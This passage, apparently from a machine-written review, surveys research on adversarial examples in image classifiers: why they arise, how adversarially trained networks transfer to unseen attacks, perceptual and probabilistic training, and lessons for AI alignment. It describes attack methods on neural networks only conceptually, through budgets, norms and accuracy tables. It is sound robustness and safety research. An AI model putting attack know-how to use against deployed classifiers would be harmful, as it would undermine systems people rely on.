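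The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the labels, and the weighted sum of all the patterns is such a direction. Normal images hardly activate the mixture, so ordinary training doesn't remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, as d grows, the network's clean error approaches zero while its robust error approaches 100% at a small l2 budget, even with unlimited training images. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures, which changes only a vanishing share of the weights and brings the robust error close to zero.

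Besides using artificial data, the proof assumes that the neurons' thresholds rise on a fixed schedule, that the output weights never change, and that adversarial training starts from a network that has completed ordinary training. Under these assumptions, a one-step attack during training is enough to make the network resist every attack within the budget. On CIFAR-10, however, Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training failed at larger budgets.

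Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li on CIFAR-10 partly agree with the theory. In a ResNet-34, adversarial training left most neurons' weights pointing in much the same direction as before. However, the researchers stopped this training as soon as robust accuracy had recovered, because the weights may drift further in a longer run. Stopping early favours finding small changes. The theory also implies almost no loss of clean accuracy, but in a full run at 8/255 that started from an ordinary network, clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 73.7%, and robust accuracy reached only 46.0%. Either the network lost something useful along with the mixtures, or it could not learn the robust patterns well enough.

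They also fixed the early layers of a network at weights from adversarial training and trained only the later layers in the ordinary way. Robust accuracy was 0%, so ordinary training can evidently make a network fragile even when its early features are robust.

Dense mixtures resemble superposition, since each neuron responds slightly to every pattern. But this network has more neurons than there are patterns, and the patterns don't overlap, so lack of room can't be the cause. The weighted sum of all the patterns predicts the label perfectly if there is no noise, and about 63% of the time if the noise is three times as strong as a typical signal. That makes it a useful non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, but the network doesn't need it because the robust patterns are sufficient.

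Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that both gradient descent and the structure of the data are necessary for the vulnerability. A robust network would fit their training data equally well, but gradient descent doesn't produce it. On some other kinds of data, ordinary training produces the most robust classifier.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Bereska and colleagues propose changing a network's design to limit superposition and then measuring its robustness. If such a network, trained on unaltered photographs, were nearly as robust at 8/255 as an adversarially trained one, superposition would be a main cause. If its robustness stayed near zero, as it did for the network of Crawford and colleagues after losing most of its apparent bugs, fragile patterns in the data would be enough to keep it vulnerable. Clean accuracy would also be informative, because removing a weakness that comes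 only from the network shouldn't make it worse at classifying ordinary photographs.

The same approach would work for class regions. Someone could train a network to have lower-dimensional ones without showing it any attacked images. If its robust accuracy rose, that would suggest that the regions' dimension affects robustness and isn't just another way of measuring it.

Bereska and colleagues also suggest training one sparse autoencoder on both an ordinary and a robust network. This could show whether adversarial training replaces fragile features, as the data account implies, or keeps them and adds protected versions.

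Repeating the experiment on mislabelled dogs with two networks that have very little superposition would be the clearest test of whether adversarial examples come from interference or from patterns in the data. One network would be attacked, and the other would be trained on the resulting images with shifted labels. If the second network still learned to recognise real cats, interference could hardly be the reason, and the attack must have added something that real cats have. If attacks on the first network still succeeded but the second learned nothing useful, the case for useful non-robust features would be much weaker than it has looked since 2019.

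## Unseen attacks: whether adversarial training removes the cause or the symptom

Adversarial training could lead a network to rely on the same features of an image as people do, in which case the network should also resist kinds of small changes it wasn't trained on. Or it could teach the network to withstand only the kind it was trained on. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by testing the network on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

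### From one kind of change to another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 against one kind of attack and tested them against others. They used l-infinity attacks at 4/255 and l1 attacks, which limit the total change across all of an image's values. Their l1 limit of 2000/255, about 7.8, lets an attacker move seven of an image's 3,072 values from one end of the range to the other. They also rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels.

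The network trained on l-infinity attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only about 19% under l1 attacks and 9% under rotations and shifts. Networks trained directly on the other attacks got about 66% right under l1 attacks and 83% under rotations and shifts. An ordinary network got 5.9% right under rotations and shifts, so l-infinity training hardly helped against them.

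On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 ignored pixel values below a threshold. Most of a digit image is black, with pixel values of 0, and no change within that budget can push a black pixel past the threshold. This is only a patch, because an l2 attack with a budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels by 0.5 each, which takes them all past the threshold. The network got 91.4% of images right under l-infinity attacks, but only 6.8% when the attacker could also use l1 and l2 changes. The threshold also keeps PGD from finding a useful gradient, because brightening a black pixel slightly has no effect on the output.

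A defender who knows the attacks in advance can do much better. For each image, Tramèr and Boneh ran two attacks and trained on whichever raised the loss more. On CIFAR-10, this gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose between l-infinity and l1 changes, compared with 16.4% for l-infinity training alone. Training on l-infinity changes and rotations gave 65.7%, up from 8.7%. But accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller l-infinity change, even though the model had trained on both types of change.

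Some newer ImageNet networks retain more of their robustness against attacks they weren't trained on. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) trained networks only on l-infinity attacks at 4/255, then tested them with l2 attacks at a budget of 2 and l1 attacks at a budget of 75. The table includes a ResNet-50 from earlier work for comparison. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design that normally begins by cutting the image into separate square patches, as a transformer does. The networks marked "overlapping" begin instead with several small convolutions whose windows overlap.

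| Network | Clean (%) | l-infinity, trained (%) | l2, unseen (%) | l1, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.44 | 35.54 | 18.16 | 3.90 |
| Small ConvNeXt, patches | 72.40 | 48.60 | 38.02 | 14.88 |
| Small ConvNeXt, overlapping | 72.72 | 49.46 | 48.42 | 24.52 |
| Large ConvNeXt, overlapping | 75.90 | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| Large transformer, overlapping | 76.30 | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |

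Changing the first layers of the small ConvNeXt raised its accuracy by less than 1 point under the attack used in training and by about 10 points under each unseen attack. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open. Altering the training images more heavily, such as by blending two of them, raised the patch-based ConvNeXt's l-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its l2 accuracy by 4.3.

Robustness transfers much more reliably to a larger budget in the same norm. The large ConvNeXt, trained at 4/255, still got 30.4% right at 8/255. Further training at 8/255 raised this only to 33.2%, though a longer run might have raised it more.

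ImageNet scores at 4/255 have risen since 2023, but the table gives good reason not to assume that robustness to other attacks has improved as much. In 2026, *Auto-ART* still found failures under other norms among CIFAR-10 networks.

### When more training transfers less

An attacker can always switch methods. Advertisers, for example, alter their ads to get past ad blockers trained on older ones. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore kept six attacks out of training: l1 changes, warping, changes to the frequencies in a compressed image file, artificial fog, artificial snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. An optimiser adjusted each attack to fool the network, for instance by giving the snowflakes the brightness and direction that did the most harm.

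They scored a network against attack A at six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy any network reached by training on that attack. A score of 100 means the network matches the best network trained on that attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six held-out attacks. All the networks classify ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

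| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | l-infinity score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, 2400/255 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| l-infinity and l2 together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

An ordinary network scores 14 on the held-out attacks. Adversarial training would leave that score nearly unchanged if it treated only the symptom, and would raise it to near 100 if it removed the cause completely. Training at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, closes about a third of the gap between those scores, and the best l2 training closes a little over two fifths. Networks do learn something general, since l2 attacks look nothing like snow or warping, yet l2 training helped against both. Fog was the only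 held-out attack against which l2 training brought no substantial gain.

Raising the l-infinity perturbation size used in training above 8/255 lowered the held-out score. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the l-infinity score rose by 17 points while the held-out score fell by almost 5, so a researcher who tested only with l-infinity attacks would have missed the decline. Adding l-infinity attacks to l2 training took about twice the compute and hardly changed the result.

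Kang and colleagues included attacks large enough to be plainly visible, which makes their test harder than the leaderboard's. Dividing by the best trained network's accuracy partly corrects for this, because that network should also misclassify images that have become unrecognisable.

### Why a robust feature depends on the norm

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues can resist both l-infinity and l1 changes. Changing each of the task's 3,072 weak features by 0.11 makes them look like the other class. This change has a size of 0.11 under the l-infinity norm but about 333 under the l1 norm. Flipping the one reliable feature, for example from +1 to −1, takes a change of 2 under either norm. The reliable feature is therefore robust to l-infinity attacks, while the weak features together are robust to l1 attacks.

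Suppose the attacker may change each feature by 0.11, or change all of them by a total of 2. Take an input from class +1 and let an l-infinity attack move its weak features. Take another from class −1 and let an l1 attack flip its reliable feature. Both now have weak features typical of class −1 and a reliable feature that usually equals +1. They come from exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one class is wrong for the other. For every classifier,

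$$\tfrac12\left(\text{error under l-infinity attack}+\text{error under l1 attack}\right)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

which is no better than always giving the same answer. In a task like this, it makes no sense to call a feature non-robust without naming the attack, and adversarial training can only move a network from one fragile feature to another.

Robustness to one kind of perturbation seems to conflict less with robustness to another when the images are photographs. People recognise objects despite faint noise, small rotations and a few wrong pixels, so features that survive all of these must exist. The joint training on CIFAR-10 also suggests this, as it reached 61.1%, only about 5 points below the 66% that would have been possible with no conflict between the two norms.

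### Attacks defined by what people notice

Norms stand in for "too small to notice", so a better stand-in might transfer better. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm with a distance called LPIPS, which compares two images by how an existing image network responds to them:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here φ(x) lists the activations in all the network's layers, rescaled so that no layer dominates. To check the distance, they showed people a photograph and an altered copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across about 14,000 answers and seven types of attack, the LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

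They then ran adversarial training with the usual min-max objective, but let the attacker make any change within a fixed LPIPS distance. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of images that each network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean (%) | l-infinity 8/255 (%) | l2 1.0 (%) | Warping (%) | Recolouring (%) | All four (%) |
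|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| l2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, but it beat training on all of them and took about a quarter of the time. It also did better against warping than a network trained only on warping, which reached 53.9%. To explain the transfer, Laidlaw and colleagues measured typical attacks and found that those people notice about equally are at very different l2 or l-infinity distances from the original image, but at similar LPIPS distances. One moderate LPIPS budget therefore covers them all.

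But the perceptual network was 20 points less accurate than the l-infinity network under l-infinity attack and 15 points less accurate on clean images. A thorough LPIPS attack reduced its accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10, and that of the best of the ImageNet-100 networks to 2.4%. Training used a faster and weaker version of the same attack, which may account for some of the failure. A good description of which image changes shouldn't matter is apparently not enough if training can't find the worst of them.

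### Robustness as a human preference

If a fragile pattern really predicts the label, a network that uses it is doing what it was trained to do. Training a network to recognise cats rewards it for using both the ears and a faint texture, as long as both help. People object to the texture because they can't see it and don't want it to decide the answer. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a mismatch between the geometry of the data and a notion of robustness that people specify. On this view, people have to add robustness to the objective as a further preference. Adversarial training is one way to do so. The threat model specifies which changes to the image should make no difference, and the loss penalises the network when they do.

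There is a fair case that adversarial training fixes the root cause. The ordinary loss does not penalize fragility, and adversarial training adds that penalty instead of screening out suspicious images afterwards. The partial transfer of robustness to snow and warping supports this view, as does Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks change what people see.

People want a classifier's answer to stay the same for as long as the picture still shows a cat. A norm limit, such as a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, is a proxy for that, and networks can fit the proxy without doing what people want. The MNIST threshold is an example, and so is the fall in the held-out score when Kang and colleagues trained at larger budgets. The proxy also fails when a permitted change alters what people see in the picture, because the loss then penalises a network for agreeing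 with them.

Whether adversarial training treats the cause depends on what one takes the cause to be. If the cause is that the loss function doesn't penalize fragility, adversarial training corrects it for the listed changes. But if the cause is the network's reliance on patterns that people don't use, the held-out scores suggest that most of that reliance remains. The preference argument also doesn't cover every attack, because some exploit quirks of a single network that don't help it fit the data.

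### Average robustness instead of worst-case robustness

People could also ask for a different kind of robustness. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, a different team from the one behind TRADES, want a network to be right on most of the images around a photograph, not necessarily on all of them. They measure probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations that leave the answer correct. Their training method draws attacked images x′ at random, with probability

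$$p(x')\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(c_2\,L(x',y)-c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2\right)$$

Images that are close to the photograph x and have a high loss therefore come up most often. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between closeness and loss.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised probabilistic robustness at the highest noise level to 80.62%, from 77.03% with standard PGD training. Clean accuracy was about the same, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. The noise figures apparently count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, because at lower noise levels they exceed its clean accuracy.

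The theory behind the method is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Written out, it comes to

$$\text{probabilistic robustness}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{average loss under random noise}}{\text{smallest loss at which the network errs}}$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.1, accuracy under that noise must therefore be at least 86%.

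To raise this bound, the method gives less weight to attacked images with very high losses. With exact weights, the method would be equivalent to ordinary training on randomly noisy images, which gave almost no worst-case robustness in earlier work. In practice, the weights are proportional to exp(−βL), with a suggested β of 0.001. An image with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of an image with a loss of 0, so the weighting can hardly matter. Without the weighting, the network still scored 79.81%. Most of the gain over PGD training therefore seems to come from drawing the attacks at random.

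### If the cause is in the data, is the remedy?

Even if fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, collecting more ordinary photographs would not remove it. Ordinary photographs of cats all contain both the ears and the texture, so adding more leaves both as predictive as before. Whatever makes a classifier rely on the ears rather than the texture has to come from outside the photographs. In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict between accuracy and robustness persists even with unlimited data.

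The robust datasets were meant to build that preference into the images, but training on them gave almost no robustness at 8/255. A fixed dataset doesn't change when a network picks up new fragile patterns, whereas adversarial training makes new images whenever the network changes.

The next table lists interventions of each kind. The tests differ from row to row, so only the two figures within a cell can be compared.

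| What changed | Clean accuracy (%) | Standard attack | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: a billion web photographs, no attacks | 95.9 to 97.1 | l-infinity score, 2.5 to 3.0 | held-out score, 13.4 to 19.0 |
| Data: random mixtures of image alterations (AugMix), no attacks | 94.2 to 95.1 | l-infinity score, 2.7 to 6.1 | held-out score, 13.2 to 23.2 |
| Objective: ordinary to l-infinity training at 4/255 | 86.7 to 83.9 | l-infinity score, 7.3 to 72.1 | held-out score, 14.0 to 42.3 |
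| Objective: PGD to probabilistic training | 82.00 to 82.44 | PGD, 45.80% to 32.53% | random noise, 77.03% to 80.62% |
| Architecture: patches to overlapping windows | 72.40 to 72.72 | l-infinity, 48.60% to 49.46% | l2, 38.02% to 48.42% |
| Attack definition: l-infinity to perceptual | 81.7 to 72.6 | l-infinity, 55.7% to 45.0% | all five attacks, 0.5% to 32.5% |

The first three rows come from Kang and colleagues and are scored the same way. Training on a billion web photographs helped much less than including attacks in the training objective. AugMix helped more than the photographs and did not reduce clean accuracy, but it too left networks with almost no robustness to l-infinity attacks. The last row shows Laidlaw and colleagues' results on ImageNet-100, where the five attacks include the l-infinity one.

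Data matter far more once the training objective includes attacks, as the gains from synthetic images on CIFAR-10 showed. Such images help a network learn to classify without the patterns it should avoid, even though they don't identify those patterns. The cause can therefore lie partly in the data while the remedy lies mostly in the objective and the attack definition. Data and architecture then determine how well the remedy works.

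### Lessons for AI alignment

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. They see the persistence of these examples as a cautionary tale. An image classifier has to behave well on far more possible images than anyone can check, and more than a decade of research has not achieved this. They suggest that good behaviour over all possible texts and images may be even harder to achieve.

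They support the comparison with measurements of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions instead of class labels. They searched for small images that CLIP rated as a very close match for "a photo of a cat". These had a participation ratio of 2,650 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of cats, so learning from captions had evidently not made the network much more selective. With full-sized images, however, a string of random letters gave about the same ratio as a real description. This adds to the suspicion that the ratio largely reflects the random noise each search starts from.

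Salvatore and colleagues did not test safety training, so applying their lesson to it relies on an imperfect analogy. People mostly agree on whether a picture shows a cat, so researchers can check a classifier's answers. Alignment is harder in this respect because people agree less about values, and no one has an equivalent of the 8/255 limit for how far a request may vary before the right response changes.

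In another respect it may be easier. The 2026 probabilistic network was correct about 80% of the time under strong random noise and 33% of the time under a PGD attack, so a system can be fairly dependable until someone searches for its failures. Alignment researchers have more reason to worry about the image results if they expect such a search. In that case, the experiments with held-out attacks are the most relevant, because heavier training on one kind of attack raised the score on that attack while protection against the others declined.
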